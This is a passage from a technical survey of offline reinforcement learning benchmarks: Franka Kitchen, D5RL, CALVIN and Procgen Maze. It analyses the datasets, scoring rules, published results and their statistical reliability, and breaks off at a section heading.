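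The start doesn't vary much either. According to Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, the documentation for the current version of the simulator, every episode begins with the doors closed, the burners and light off, and the kettle on the bottom left burner. So Kitchen, like D4RL's AntMaze, tests a single goal per dataset.

### One set of recordings, two goals

The partial and mixed datasets very probably contain the same recordings. They have the same number of steps, and D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* gives a single folder of Gupta and colleagues' demonstrations as the raw material for its Kitchen data. For the copies in Minari, the dataset library, de Lazcano's *Mixed* and *Partial* both list 156,560 steps in 621 episodes, with different goals. Rafailov and colleagues also draw both of their versions of the task from one pool, which they count as 513 recordings.

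Only comparing the files would settle the matter, because matching totals are not proof. The documentation also contains errors and inconsistencies. Farama Foundation's *Kitchen* page assigns the sliding-cabinet goal to all three datasets, which contradicts de Lazcano's specification and Park and colleagues' description of the mixed dataset. An earlier conversion of the partial dataset by de Lazcano has 125,529 steps in 555 episodes, and Farama Foundation warns that some Minari datasets differ from D4RL's originals.

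If the recordings are the same, "partial" and "mixed" describe how the data relates to a goal. The difference still matters to an ordinary offline method, because the stored rewards depend on the goal. A goal-conditioned method such as HIQL discards those rewards and relabels the data, so it would learn from the same recordings in both cases, and only the goal at test time would differ.

### Partial credit

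Gupta and colleagues scored a policy by how many of four subtasks it completed. D4RL kept this count and multiplied it by 25.

The simulator counts a subtask as complete when the object's joint values come within 0.3 of their target. This tolerance is the same for every object, although the objects move by different amounts. The sliding cabinet's target is 0.37 metres, so if its closed position is 0, sliding it 7 centimetres, about a fifth of the way, is enough. The burner knob's target is −0.88 radians, so it must turn about two thirds of the way.

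A score of 50 therefore does not show whether a policy ever completes the whole task. For their own policies, before any practice in the simulator, Gupta and colleagues reported both the average count and how often the policy completed all four subtasks:

| Method | Average subtasks (of 4) | All four completed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level copying | 2.4 | 21.7% |
| GCBC | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| GCBC without relabelling | 1.78 | 7.6% |

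Two-level copying finished the task more than twice as often as GCBC, but D4RL's scale gives partial credit, so the scores would be only five points apart, at 60 and 55. When they did not finish, both averaged about two subtasks, so the advantage of two-level copying came entirely from finishing more often. For Kitchen, *HIQL* reports only the partial-credit score.

### Whether mixed is harder

In Fu and colleagues' own results, some methods scored higher on mixed than on partial, although lower scores might be expected if mixed requires the most generalisation. Behavioural cloning scored 33.8 on partial and 47.5 on mixed, and CQL scored 49.8 and 51.0. BEAR, another method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 13.1 and 47.2. Two other methods did worse on mixed.

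In *HIQL*, five of the six rows show a higher score on mixed. The scores below are averages over eight runs with their standard deviations, and the last column gives the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent:

| Method | Partial | Mixed | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 38.5 ± 11.8 | 46.7 ± 20.1 | +8.2 | 8.2 |
| HGCBC | 32.0 ± 16.7 | 46.8 ± 17.6 | +14.8 | 8.6 |
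| GCIVL | 39.2 ± 13.5 | 51.3 ± 12.8 | +12.1 | 6.6 |
| GC-POR | 18.4 ± 14.3 | 27.9 ± 17.9 | +9.5 | 8.1 |
| HIQL | 65.0 ± 9.2 | 67.7 ± 6.8 | +2.7 | 4.0 |
| HIQL without the code | 46.3 ± 8.6 | 36.8 ± 20.1 | −9.5 | 7.7 |

No single difference reaches twice its standard error. Averaged over the six rows, scores are 6.3 points higher on mixed, with a standard error of 3.0. This is modest evidence that these methods score higher on mixed, and there is no evidence that they score lower.

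The two tests have different goals, so this doesn't refute Fu and colleagues. Turning a burner may simply be easier to learn than sliding a cabinet, despite the cabinet's generous tolerance, or people may have done it more often in the recordings. Plain behavioural cloning offers a rough check, since it copies the recordings whatever the goal is. If the recordings are the same, cloned policies should do equally well in both tests on the microwave, the kettle and the light, so the fourth subtask must account for the whole 13.7-point gap. The policies would have to turn the burner about 55 percentage points more often than they slide the cabinet. Some of this gap may be chance, because Fu and colleagues averaged over only three runs, but any real part of it has nothing to do with generalisation.

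The scoring weakens the test further. The goal of partial (microwave, kettle, light and sliding cabinet) is also one of Gupta and colleagues' example goals. A policy that reproduces a recording of this sequence scores 100 on partial. It scores 75 on mixed, because it completes three of the four target subtasks and the sliding cabinet doesn't count. Every mixed score in *HIQL* is below 75, so a policy could have obtained any of them without completing the mixed task.

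To test Fu and colleagues' statement about what it takes to finish that task, one would need the percentage of episodes in which a policy completes all four subtasks, preferably with the same policy tried on both goals.

### What completing mixed would take

Fu and colleagues present the mixed dataset as a test of stitching. Rafailov and colleagues disagree, because no sequence of recorded states leads to the solution. They call the ability it requires combinatorial generalisation, using the term in a stronger sense than Ghugare and colleagues did.

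In a maze, a route can switch from one recording to another at a location they share. In the kitchen, two recordings share a state only if every object is in the same position. Suppose the robot has opened the microwave, moved the kettle and turned on the burner, and only the light switch remains. No recording shows the light being switched on after those three subtasks, because no recording completes all four. Other recordings show people switching on the light with the burner off or the microwave closed. The policy can use those examples only if it has learned that the burner and the microwave door do not affect how the arm should reach for the switch.

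Temporal-difference learning doesn't provide this by itself, because it passes values back along recorded transitions and the final arrangement here is missing from the data. Any success depends on the neural network's outputs for arrangements outside the data. Fu and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since they also wrote that Kitchen requires generalisation to unseen states and not just the reuse of recorded trajectories.

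HIQL's results suggest that how a method represents subgoals matters in Kitchen. HIQL did about as well without its compact subgoal code in the medium and large AntMaze tasks, but in Kitchen the code raised its score by 19 points on partial and 31 on mixed, both about four times their standard error. Without the code, the high-level policy must predict a complete state, including every joint and object. GC-POR also predicts complete states, always a single step ahead, and it had the lowest scores. The code may help by leaving out irrelevant objects, but Park and colleagues did not test this directly.

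Without the actions from three quarters of the mixed recordings, HIQL still scored 59.1, compared with 51.3 for GCIVL with all the actions. HIQL needs actions only for its low-level policy, so choosing which arrangement to aim for next seems to account for much of its score.

### D5RL's cameras and moving furniture

Rafailov and colleagues argue that D4RL scores are increasingly at their ceiling and that many of its tasks are unlike real robotics. In the original Kitchen, for example, the policy receives the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to work out from cameras. The objects also start in the same places every time.

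D5RL has a standard kitchen and a randomised one. The standard kitchen keeps Gupta and colleagues' recordings but replaces the object positions with two small camera images. The randomised kitchen changes the type and position of the kettle and microwave between episodes, so the arm needs different grasps, and it also varies textures, lighting and camera angles. For this kitchen, Rafailov and colleagues recorded nearly 20 hours of new data from people controlling the arm. Their tests used 500 expert demonstrations of one task and 1,000 play episodes, in which operators of varying skill moved between two and six objects in random order.

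Rafailov and colleagues swapped D4RL's names. Their "mixed" has the sliding-cabinet goal and some full demonstrations, and their "partial" has the burner goal and none. The table below therefore labels the tasks by their fourth subtask. The scores appear to be fractions of the maximum and are multiplied by 100 here:

| Method | Standard, cabinet | Standard, burner | Randomised, expert data | Randomised play, cabinet | Randomised play, burner |
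|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.1 | 47.4 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Cloning with a diffusion model | 25.3 | 16.3 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 45.7 | 42.7 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| TD3+BC | 0.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| CQL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A diffusion model generates actions by gradually removing noise, and TD3+BC combines a learned value function with a cloning term.

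Behavioural cloning scored about as well from camera images in the standard kitchen as Fu and colleagues' version did from exact positions, so the cameras alone did not hurt it. In the randomised kitchen, its score fell to 14 with expert data and to between 5 and 8 with play data. Most of the drop probably comes from the variation in the scene, although the recordings changed too. A high score in the original Kitchen is therefore poor evidence that a policy could cope with a kettle in a new place.

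Of the value-based methods, implicit Q-learning roughly matched cloning, and CQL fell from about 50 with exact positions to 0 with images. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement-learning methods do not reliably beat simple cloning on realistic robot tasks. Their results support this for the methods they tested, although CQL's score of 0 in both standard tasks could reflect poor tuning for images as much as a limit of the method. They did not test HIQL or any other method with subgoals.

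In the standard kitchen, behavioural cloning scored almost the same on the partial and mixed goals. The difference was 1.3 points, compared with 13.7 in Fu and colleagues' results. Either the burner's advantage depends on what the policy observes, or a good part of it was chance.

### Scores and use in 2025 and 2026

Kitchen still leaves room for improvement, so Rafailov and colleagues' complaint about ceilings applies less to Kitchen than to the smaller mazes. Progress has been slow, though. HIQL scored 67.7 on mixed in 2023. Wizwand, a website that collects published scores, lists results through December 2025 in *Offline Reinforcement Learning on D4RL Kitchen-mixed v0 (test)*, and the highest is 67.5, by D-MPC. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning on D4RL Kitchen kitchen-partial v0 (test)*, the highest score is 75.8, by A2PO in March 2024, and the best entry from December 2025 is 73.8.

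These lists reverse the pattern in *HIQL* for the strongest methods. The five methods with the highest scores on partial all did worse on mixed, by between 2 and 19 points:

| Method | Partial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| A2PO | 75.8 | 64.2 |
| EQL | 74.5 | 55.6 |
| MPDiffuser with ranking | 73.8 | 66.9 |
| D-MPC | 73.3 | 67.5 |
| MPDiffuser | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| CQL | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 46.3 | 51.0 |
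| Behavioural cloning (2020 scores) | 33.8 | 47.5 |

This is what one would expect if Fu and colleagues were right. Weak policies earn credit for whichever subtasks are easiest, while strong ones can exploit the complete solutions in the partial dataset, which the mixed dataset lacks. No listed mixed score exceeds 75, which is what completing three subtasks earns. A2PO scores 75.8 on partial, so its policies must have completed the whole task at least occasionally. The explanation is tentative, because selecting the methods that did best on partial favours those that were lucky there, and the scores come from different papers.

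Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. On the complete dataset, Fu and colleagues reported 43.8 for CQL, whereas Wizwand's *Offline Reinforcement Learning on D4RL kitchen-complete* lists a June 2025 result of 7.8 for CQL without added data. It also lists 61.7 for Decision Transformer, and 67.9 when the BiTrajDiff method adds artificial trajectories. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues recommended tuning methods on some tasks and scoring them on others, but the task pairs they listed for this do not include Kitchen.

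Researchers were still reporting results on all three datasets in 2025. Wizwand's lists have no entries from 2026, but such lists are rarely complete. The Farama Foundation's current simulator lets a tester combine any of seven subtasks, which allows 35 goals of four subtasks each. The published D4RL scores cover two of those 35 goals.

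## CALVIN: a large body of undirected robot data

In CALVIN, as in Franka Kitchen, a simulated Franka arm opens, slides and switches things, but CALVIN's recordings are much longer and the people who made them had no task to complete. Two different tests are called CALVIN. In the original benchmark, a policy sees the scene through cameras and follows written instructions one at a time. In a later version for goal-reaching, the policy receives a short list of numbers and must bring about one arrangement of objects. The two tests use the same recordings, but their scores can't be compared.

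### Four desks and 24 hours of play

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) contains four simulated scenes, called A, B, C and D. Each has a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch for a light bulb, a button for a green LED and three coloured blocks. The desk, arm and fixed camera stay in the same place in every scene, but the textures and the positions of the door, drawer, switch and button differ.

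Three people steered the arm in virtual reality for about six hours in each scene, producing some 2.4 million steps at 30 steps per second. They had no training, knew nothing about the tests, and were told only to explore without dropping objects from the table. This is play data in a stricter sense than in AntMaze, where a planner chose each destination, or in Kitchen, where people moved four objects in each recording. Undirected collection also leaves some behaviours rare, especially those that require another action first, such as taking a block out of the drawer.

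Mees and colleagues defined 34 tasks. Twenty-six involve the blocks, and the other eight are opening and closing the drawer, sliding the door left and right, and turning each of the two lights on and off. The simulator detects a completed task by comparing the first and last states of a stretch of behaviour. For example, the drawer has to move at least 10 centimetres, and the sliding door at least 12.

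Mees and colleagues used the same detector to label recordings automatically. They collected more than 400 written instructions from crowd workers and attached them to about 1% of the data, to imitate settings where labels are expensive.

### Five instructions in a row

A policy can train on scene D alone, on all four scenes, or on A, B and C. The test is always in scene D, so the last option shows whether a policy can handle a desk it has never seen. The test instructions are worded differently from those in training.

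Mees and colleagues used two evaluations. In the first, the policy attempts each of the 34 tasks ten times, starting from the first state of a demonstration it has not seen. The second consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the policy receives each new instruction only after completing the current one. The arm starts each chain in a neutral position because its position in a demonstration can reveal the task.

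*MAST-VLA* (2026), which follows the standard protocol, allows 360 steps for each instruction. If cᵢ is the number of instructions completed in chain i, Success@k is the proportion of the N chains with cᵢ of at least k, and the usual summary is

average length = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ = Σₖ Success@k, with k running from 1 to 5.

A perfect policy scores 5, and the first policy that Mees and colleagues tested scored far below that. They trained it with multi-context imitation learning (MCIL), which copies recorded actions. MCIL takes short windows of 16 to 32 steps and treats the last state of each as the goal. If a window is labelled with an instruction, the instruction can replace that state as the goal. The unlabelled recordings therefore teach the policy to control the arm, and the labelled ones connect that skill to language.

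These are the results with the fixed camera alone, in percent, with the average length worked out from the formula above:

| Training scenes | Single tasks | 1 in a row | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 53.9 | 48.9 | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| A, B, C and D | 35.6 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A, B and C | 38.6 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

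Even in the easiest setting, a policy that had completed the first instruction completed the second only about a quarter of the time. Mees and colleagues noticed that success depended heavily on where the arm started, and that the policy sometimes moved the red block when told to move the blue one.

Adding recordings from three other scenes to those from scene D lowered every score. Mees and colleagues suggest that simply pooling data from several settings can be brittle. However, when they added a camera on the gripper, the policy trained on all four scenes carried out the first instruction slightly more often than the policy trained only on D (37.3% against 34.4%).

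### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Policies now come close to the maximum, even in the unseen scene. *π_RL* (2025) starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into actions. After training only on recordings from scenes A, B and C, the model completed an average of 3.84 of the five instructions in scene D, which is an offline result. Online reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised the average to 4.72, with the policy completing all five instructions in 87% of chains.

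Behavioural cloning is also strong now. The method in *CounterAlign* (2026) only slightly outperformed it when trained on A, B and C. *CounterAlign* suggests, but does not test, that large and diverse data may make up for some of the weaknesses of cloning. CALVIN has about 41,800 steps for each task, compared with 6,800 in LIBERO, another robot benchmark, and it covers a wider range of states and actions.

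CALVIN scores reveal little about how well a method learns from undirected recordings. *Chain of World* (2026), for example, trains only on the demonstrations that have a written description. The benchmark also requires little planning, because it breaks the work into short steps and provides them one at a time.

### One arrangement of four objects

The goal-reaching version removes that help. *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lim and Lee, 2022) adapted CALVIN for a method that learns short skills from recordings and then practises combining them in the simulator. It used the recordings from scene D and one task with four subtasks: open the drawer, turn on the light bulb, slide the door to the left and turn on the LED. The policy receives 21 numbers instead of camera images, 15 describing the robot and six describing the objects.

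In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues reused this dataset but dropped the practice. They count 1,204 trajectories of 499 steps each, which comes to about 600,000 steps, or five and a half hours of play. Shi and colleagues count 1,239 trajectories.

| | Language benchmark | Goal-reaching version |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | One, three or four scenes | Scene D |
| What the policy observes | Camera images | 21 numbers |
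| What it is asked to do | Five instructions, one at a time | One arrangement involving four subtasks |
| Variety of the test | 1,000 chains | One goal |
| Time limit | 360 steps for each instruction | 360 steps for the whole task, in Shi and colleagues' setup |
| Score | Average length, 0 to 5 | 25 for each subtask, 0 to 100 |

Park and colleagues constructed the goal as they did for Kitchen, taking the six object values from the target arrangement and the 15 robot values from the first observation in the dataset. Most of the numbers in the goal therefore describe a robot posture unrelated to the task.

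The goal also doesn't specify the order of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues rewarded only subtasks completed in the listed order, while Park and colleagues describe rewarding any completed subtask. If the simulator still enforced the order, a policy could turn on both lights and slide the door but score 0 because it had not opened the drawer first.

### HIQL's results

Park and colleagues trained each method eight times. Dividing the scores by 25 gives the average number of subtasks completed:

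| Method | Score | Subtasks (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 17.3 ± 14.8 | 0.7 |
| HGCBC | 3.1 ± 8.8 | 0.1 |
| GCIVL | 7.8 ± 17.6 | 0.3 |
| GC-POR | 12.4 ± 18.6 | 0.5 |
| HIQL | 43.8 ± 39.5 | 1.75 |
| HIQL without the code | 23.4 ± 27.1 | 0.9 |

The standard deviations across training runs are very large. For example, eight runs scoring 100, 75, 75, 50, 50, 0, 0 and 0 would give exactly HIQL's average and standard deviation. Other combinations would too, but all of them must include both very good and very bad runs. HIQL leads GCBC by 26.5 points, with a standard error of about 15 if the runs are independent. Its lead over GCIVL is clearer, at 36 points with a similar standard error. The benefit of the compact subgoal code was well supported in Kitchen, but here it is only 1.2 standard errors.

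HGCBC's result is even more uneven across its eight runs. Its mean and standard deviation fit one run that completed one subtask in every episode and seven that never completed any. For eight non-negative scores with a given mean, the standard deviation is largest when seven of them are zero, and HGCBC's is at that limit.

The other methods often fail to complete any subtask, which Park and colleagues attribute to the high diversity of the data. They point out that CALVIN has many more trajectories than Kitchen, covering 34 subtasks in arbitrary order, which makes it hard to learn the behaviour that matters for the goal. This is plausible, but they did not vary the diversity of the data. CALVIN also differs from Kitchen in its objects, controls and goal, so comparing the two benchmarks can't isolate the effect of diversity.

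When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the trajectories, HIQL still scored 35.8, eight points lower than with all the actions. The standard deviations were above 30 in both cases, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

### Goals given as images

A third group, Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues (2022), also used scene D, to test goals given as images. In *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies on the scene's six hours of play, using only the fixed camera. In their method, TACO-RL, an upper level chooses compact plans and a lower level turns them into actions. The upper level learns with CQL on relabelled goals, and the lower level learns by imitation.

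Relabelling causes a problem when goals are images, because a policy can match most of a goal image by moving the arm to the right place and ignoring the objects. Rosete-Beas and colleagues added negative goals, images with the arm in nearly the same position but the objects arranged differently. The upper level receives no reward for these, so it has to learn to take the objects into account.

The TACO-RL paper compares its method with three others. LMP is a one-level imitation method that uses compact plans. RIL is the two-level imitation method of Gupta and colleagues, and HGCBC follows its design. The third is CQL with relabelled goals and no upper level.

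In one test, each policy received five goal images in a row, one for each task, with up to 180 steps for each. In another, it received only the final image and had 300 steps to carry out the two tasks that led to it:

| Method | Five images: tasks completed | One image: first task | One image: both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO-RL | 2.7 | 67.9% | 27.0% |
| RIL | 1.2 | 66.2% | 13.3% |
| LMP | 1.8 | 34.3% | 2.7% |
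| CQL with relabelling | 0.9 | 35.2% | 2.4% |

With five images, LMP completed the first task in 91% of chains. MCIL, a closely related method, carried out the first written instruction in 49% of chains in the same scene. The two experiments differ in other ways, but language was probably a large part of the difficulty in the original benchmark.

Every method did worse without the intermediate image. LMP completed two tasks in 63% of chains when it had an image for each task, and in 3% when it had only the final image. The final-image condition is closer to the goal-reaching version of CALVIN, which gives only the final arrangement and requires four subtasks rather than two.

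Rosete-Beas and colleagues also tried single tasks with goal images in which the arm was somewhere else, away from the object it had moved:

| Method | Put block in drawer | Open drawer | Turn on bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO-RL | 94.0% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| TACO-RL without negative goals | 77.3% | 37.3% | 9.3% |
| RIL | 74.7% | 87.3% | 92.7% |
| LMP | 78.6% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| CQL with relabelling | 67.6% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

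LMP moved the arm to its position in the goal image without making the change to the scene that the image showed. Negative goals largely fixed the same problem in TACO-RL.

Goal images are inconvenient because somebody has to supply a picture that is consistent with the current scene, but they can work outside simulation. On a real robot with nine hours of play data, TACO-RL averaged a 61% success rate over 25 tasks, compared with 40% for LMP and 11% for CQL with relabelling.

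### Diversity and other explanations

Rosete-Beas and colleagues' results suggest that diversity is unlikely to be the complete explanation. Two-level copying learned from play data from the same scene and succeeded in 77 to 93% of attempts at opening the drawer, turning on the bulb and sliding the door, so the mixture of 34 subtasks in the recordings did not prevent it from learning individual ones. Those are three of the four subtasks in Park and colleagues' goal, on which HGCBC, with the same basic design, completed an average of 0.1 subtasks. The two experiments also differ in what the policy observes, how its networks are built and how far away the goal is, so something other than the recordings must account for much of the gap.

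Diverse recordings could be a problem because few of them show the behaviour the task needs. Shi and colleagues emphasise that any particular transition from one subtask to another has a probability below 0.1% on average. That figure follows from the number of subtasks alone, because 34 subtasks form 34 × 33 = 1,122 ordered pairs, and the average pair must therefore account for about 0.09% of all transitions. If every subtask were equally likely to come next, a person who had just opened the drawer would then turn on the bulb about 3% of the time. The chance of continuing through all three remaining subtasks in order would be about one in 36,000, so the recordings probably contain few complete demonstrations, if any.

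Data on the individual subtasks is less scarce. Dividing the 600,000 steps evenly among 34 subtasks gives about 18,000 steps per subtask. Kitchen's larger datasets have about 137,000 steps and seven objects, or about 20,000 steps per object. An even split is a crude assumption, but it suggests that CALVIN has about as much relevant data as Kitchen, mixed with far more irrelevant data.

**The composed goal.** A policy that attends mainly to the arm will do badly if the arm's position in the goal is arbitrary. LMP failed this way when the goal image showed the arm elsewhere. Park and colleagues' goal has the same problem, which could explain part of GCBC's low score. The arrangement of the objects is less likely to be unfamiliar to the policy. Each of the four target objects has roughly two positions, so if people left each one in either position equally often and independently of the others,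 all four would be as required in one state out of 16.

Another result suggests that the composed goal is not the main cause. In *Policy Agnostic RL*, Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary offline methods on the same four subtasks. These methods learn from the rewards for the one task and need no goal state, yet they scored only 6 to 28 before any practice. They worked from camera images, which may have lowered their scores.

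**Distance.** CALVIN's time limit of 360 steps is not unusual. The longest D4RL AntMaze tasks take about 400 steps, and GCIVL scored above 50 in the large maze. But an ant can make steady progress towards its goal, whereas an arm in CALVIN must finish one manipulation and start an unrelated one. When Rosete-Beas and colleagues gave RIL a single image for two tasks, it completed at least one in 66% of chains and both in only 13%. Without an intermediate goal, choosing what to do next seems harder than doing it.

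The positions of three blocks take at least nine numbers, but the state has only six for all the objects. The policy therefore can't observe where the blocks are, although 26 of the 34 subtasks involve them. When a person reached for a block, the data records the arm's movement but not the block's position, so the same state can be followed by many different actions. A policy that averages these actions may do nothing useful, but none of these papers tests this.

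Mark and colleagues found some evidence that such conflicting actions matter. They describe the data as containing many modes of behaviour and expected it to favour policies that can represent several distinct actions in one state. Calibrated Q-learning, a later form of CQL, scored 6 with a standard policy, which represents a single cluster of actions. It scored 28 when combined with their own method and a diffusion policy, which can represent several clusters. Three other methods with diffusion policies scored between 13 and 19. This supports a version of the diversity explanation in which variety hurts performance when the policy is too simple to represent it. However, their method also changes how the policy is improved, so the gain may not come from the diffusion policy alone.

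**Unstable training.** Some of the differences between methods may be luck, and later results bear this out. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives new scores on what appears to be the same task. It lists the second row below as HBC and the third as IQL:

| Method | *HIQL*, 2023 | *Recursive Value Learning*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 17.3 ± 14.8 | 13.5 ± 13.2 |
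| Two-level copying | 3.1 ± 8.8 | 11.0 ± 12.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning, one level | 7.8 ± 17.6 | 12.5 ± 18.9 |
| POR | 12.4 ± 18.6 | 3.8 ± 7.2 |
| HIQL | 43.8 ± 39.5 | 20.2 ± 24.8 |

HIQL's score fell by more than half from one paper to the other, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if both papers used eight runs. Copying came first among the four weaker methods in both papers, but the order of the other three differed. HIQL completed the whole task in 3.0% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 8.5, which is consistent with one run succeeding in about a quarter of its episodes and the other seven never succeeding. Judging by both sets of scores, HIQL probably does better than the older methods, but nobody has measured the difference well.

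In the 2026 results, three methods scored slightly higher than HIQL, by less than HIQL's standard deviation, and a fourth, DCRL, scored 35.4 ± 14.4. DCRL completed the whole task in 8.5% of episodes. Apart from HIQL, none of the other ten methods ever completed it.

The 2026 scores also give some evidence that distance is a cause. Ordinary implicit Q-learning, which passes values back one step at a time, scored 12.5. TD-n, whose name suggests it looks several steps ahead, scored 24.4, and a method that learns directly from the outcomes in the recordings scored 23.3. But distance alone would not explain why CRL scored only 8.2, since it also learns from what happened later in each recording.

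*Recursive Value Learning* also tested four methods with camera images, which should show the blocks. HIQL completed an average of 1.0 subtasks with images and 0.8 with the list of numbers, while TD-n completed 0.3 with images and about 1.0 with the list. Images therefore brought no consistent improvement, but learning from them is harder in other respects, which may have hidden a benefit from seeing the blocks.

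Practice helps a great deal. Shi and colleagues' method learned the four-subtask task after pre-training on the play data and practising in the simulator. The score of Mark and colleagues' best method rose from 28 to 61 after 1,000 episodes of practice. The recordings therefore contain skills that a policy can use for this task, and offline methods fail mostly at selecting and ordering them. Very low scores may not reflect any learned skill. Shi and colleagues noticed that an arm can complete the first subtasks through random exploration, because CALVIN's objects are close together and easy to move.

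Diversity could still be part of the problem, since a wider range of behaviour leaves more options to choose from at each point. *Goal-Reaching Policy Learning from Non-Expert Observations via Effective Subgoal Guidance* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same 1,204 trajectories and the same composed goal, again with practice, but varied the diversity of the data only in AntMaze. The missing experiment in CALVIN would compare data from the full recordings with the same amount of data limited to the drawer, the door and the two lights. It would need many more than eight runs for each method. HIQL's standard deviation is 39.5, so even a 25-point difference between two sets of eight runs would be only 1.3 standard errors.

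## Procgen mazes: training on some mazes and testing on others

In AntMaze and Kitchen, researchers test a policy in the same simulated place where its training data was recorded, so it can score well by memorising one maze or one kitchen. CALVIN's language benchmark can hold back one of its four desks for testing, but one desk is a small sample. Procgen allows a much larger test because a computer can generate any number of mazes, so a policy can train on several hundred and then attempt new ones. The generalisation gap is the score in the training mazes minus the score in the new ones.

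### Generated levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Each game generates its levels from a number, so a new number gives a new level. The policy sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. The same action in the same state always has the same result.

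In the game Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. It moves only up, down, left or right, so most of the 15 actions are duplicates or do nothing. The mazes range in size from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, and their graphics vary too. The program lays them out with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins neighbouring cells in random order but skips any join that would close a loop. As a result, exactly one direct route connects any two places, and a mouse that takes a wrong turn has to backtrack.

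Cobbe and colleagues showed why new levels are necessary. When they trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels, the policies seemed to make progress, learning to complete the first several levels in most games. When the levels came in random order, the policies proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels using PPO, a standard method that learns by acting in the simulator. The policies badly overfitted the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. For routine testing, they recommend 500 training levels, roughly the number at which policies begin to generalise.

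### Oracle walks through 500 or 1,000 mazes

In 2022, *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* introduced an offline dataset for Maze that contains the result of all four moves from every position in 200 or 1,000 mazes. For *HIQL*, Park and colleagues made two different datasets, designed for goal-reaching. They computed the best route to every goal in each maze and used these routes to steer the mouse to one commanded goal after another for 1,000 steps. One dataset covers levels 0 to 499 and has 500,000 steps. The other covers levels 0 to 999 and has a million.

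The goal is also an image. In a new maze, the policy has to infer the route from a current view and a goal image that are both unfamiliar.

The evaluation uses only mazes with at least 20 dead ends. Each run draws 50 such levels and goals at random, from levels 0 to 499 for the training score and from levels 5000 to 5499 for the test score. These ranges are the same for both datasets. The score is the percentage of goals that the mouse reaches.

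Leaving out the simpler mazes matters because a mouse can solve many small ones by luck. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen to find out what score is trivially achievable in each game. In Maze, it scored 4 out of 10 on the hard setting and 5 on the easy one. Only the cheese earns a reward, so the policy must have found it in 40 to 50% of the mazes.

### Scores and gaps

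Park and colleagues trained each method eight times. HGCBC and GC-POR used HIQL's compact code for subgoals here, because predicting whole images is difficult. The gaps in the table are simple subtractions:

| Method | 500 levels, train | 500 levels, test | Gap | 1,000 levels, train | 1,000 levels, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 16.8 ± 2.8 | 14.5 ± 2.8 | 2.3 | 27.2 ± 8.9 | 12.0 ± 5.9 | 15.2 |
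| HGCBC | 14.3 ± 4.1 | 11.2 ± 3.7 | 3.1 | 15.0 ± 5.7 | 14.5 ± 5.0 | 0.5 |
| GCIVL | 72.5 ± 10.0 | 49.5 ± 10.0 | 23.0 | 78.2 ± 7.2 | 60.0 ± 10.6 | 18.2 |
| GC-POR | 75.8 ± 12.1 | 53.8 ± 14.5 | 22.0 | 82.0 ± 6.5 | 69.8 ± 7.4 | 12.2 |
| HIQL | 82.5 ± 6.0 | 64.5 ± 13.2 | 18.0 | 87.0 ± 13.9 | 78.2 ± 17.9 | 8.8 |

All three methods that learn values did better in new mazes after training on 1,000 levels, with test scores rising by 13.4 points on average. This is more than three standard errors if the scores are independent. The gap between training and test scores also shrank, by 7.9 points on average, but this is only 1.7 standard errors. HIQL's gap fell from 18.0 to 8.8, a change of about one standard error. There is therefore good evidence that the larger dataset helps in new mazes, but only modest evidence that it narrows the gap.

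GCBC's gap of 2.3 with 500 levels is much smaller than HIQL's because GCBC reached only 16.8% of the goals in the mazes it had trained on, so its score could not fall far in new ones. Such a small gap is not evidence of generalisation, since a mouse that moved at random would have a gap close to zero. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some gaps in Procgen are small only because both scores are poor. Dividing the test score by the training score doesn't solve the problem, because GCBC still looks better, keeping 86% of its training score in new mazes while HIQL keeps 78%.

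Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting a random policy's score on the same levels beside every generalization gap. One of his examples is Heist, another Procgen game set in a maze. After 8 million training steps, PPO policies scored 2.88 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random actions. With more training, the policies began to learn the training levels, where their score rose to 6.94, well above the random score of 3.54. Their score on new levels did not improve, so the gap widened.

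GCBC's results follow the same pattern. With 1,000 levels, its training score rose to 27.2 while its test score stayed low, and the gap between them grew to 15.2. Park and colleagues give no score for a random policy in these mazes, so it is unclear how far above chance GCBC's test scores are.

### Why copying fails on optimal walks

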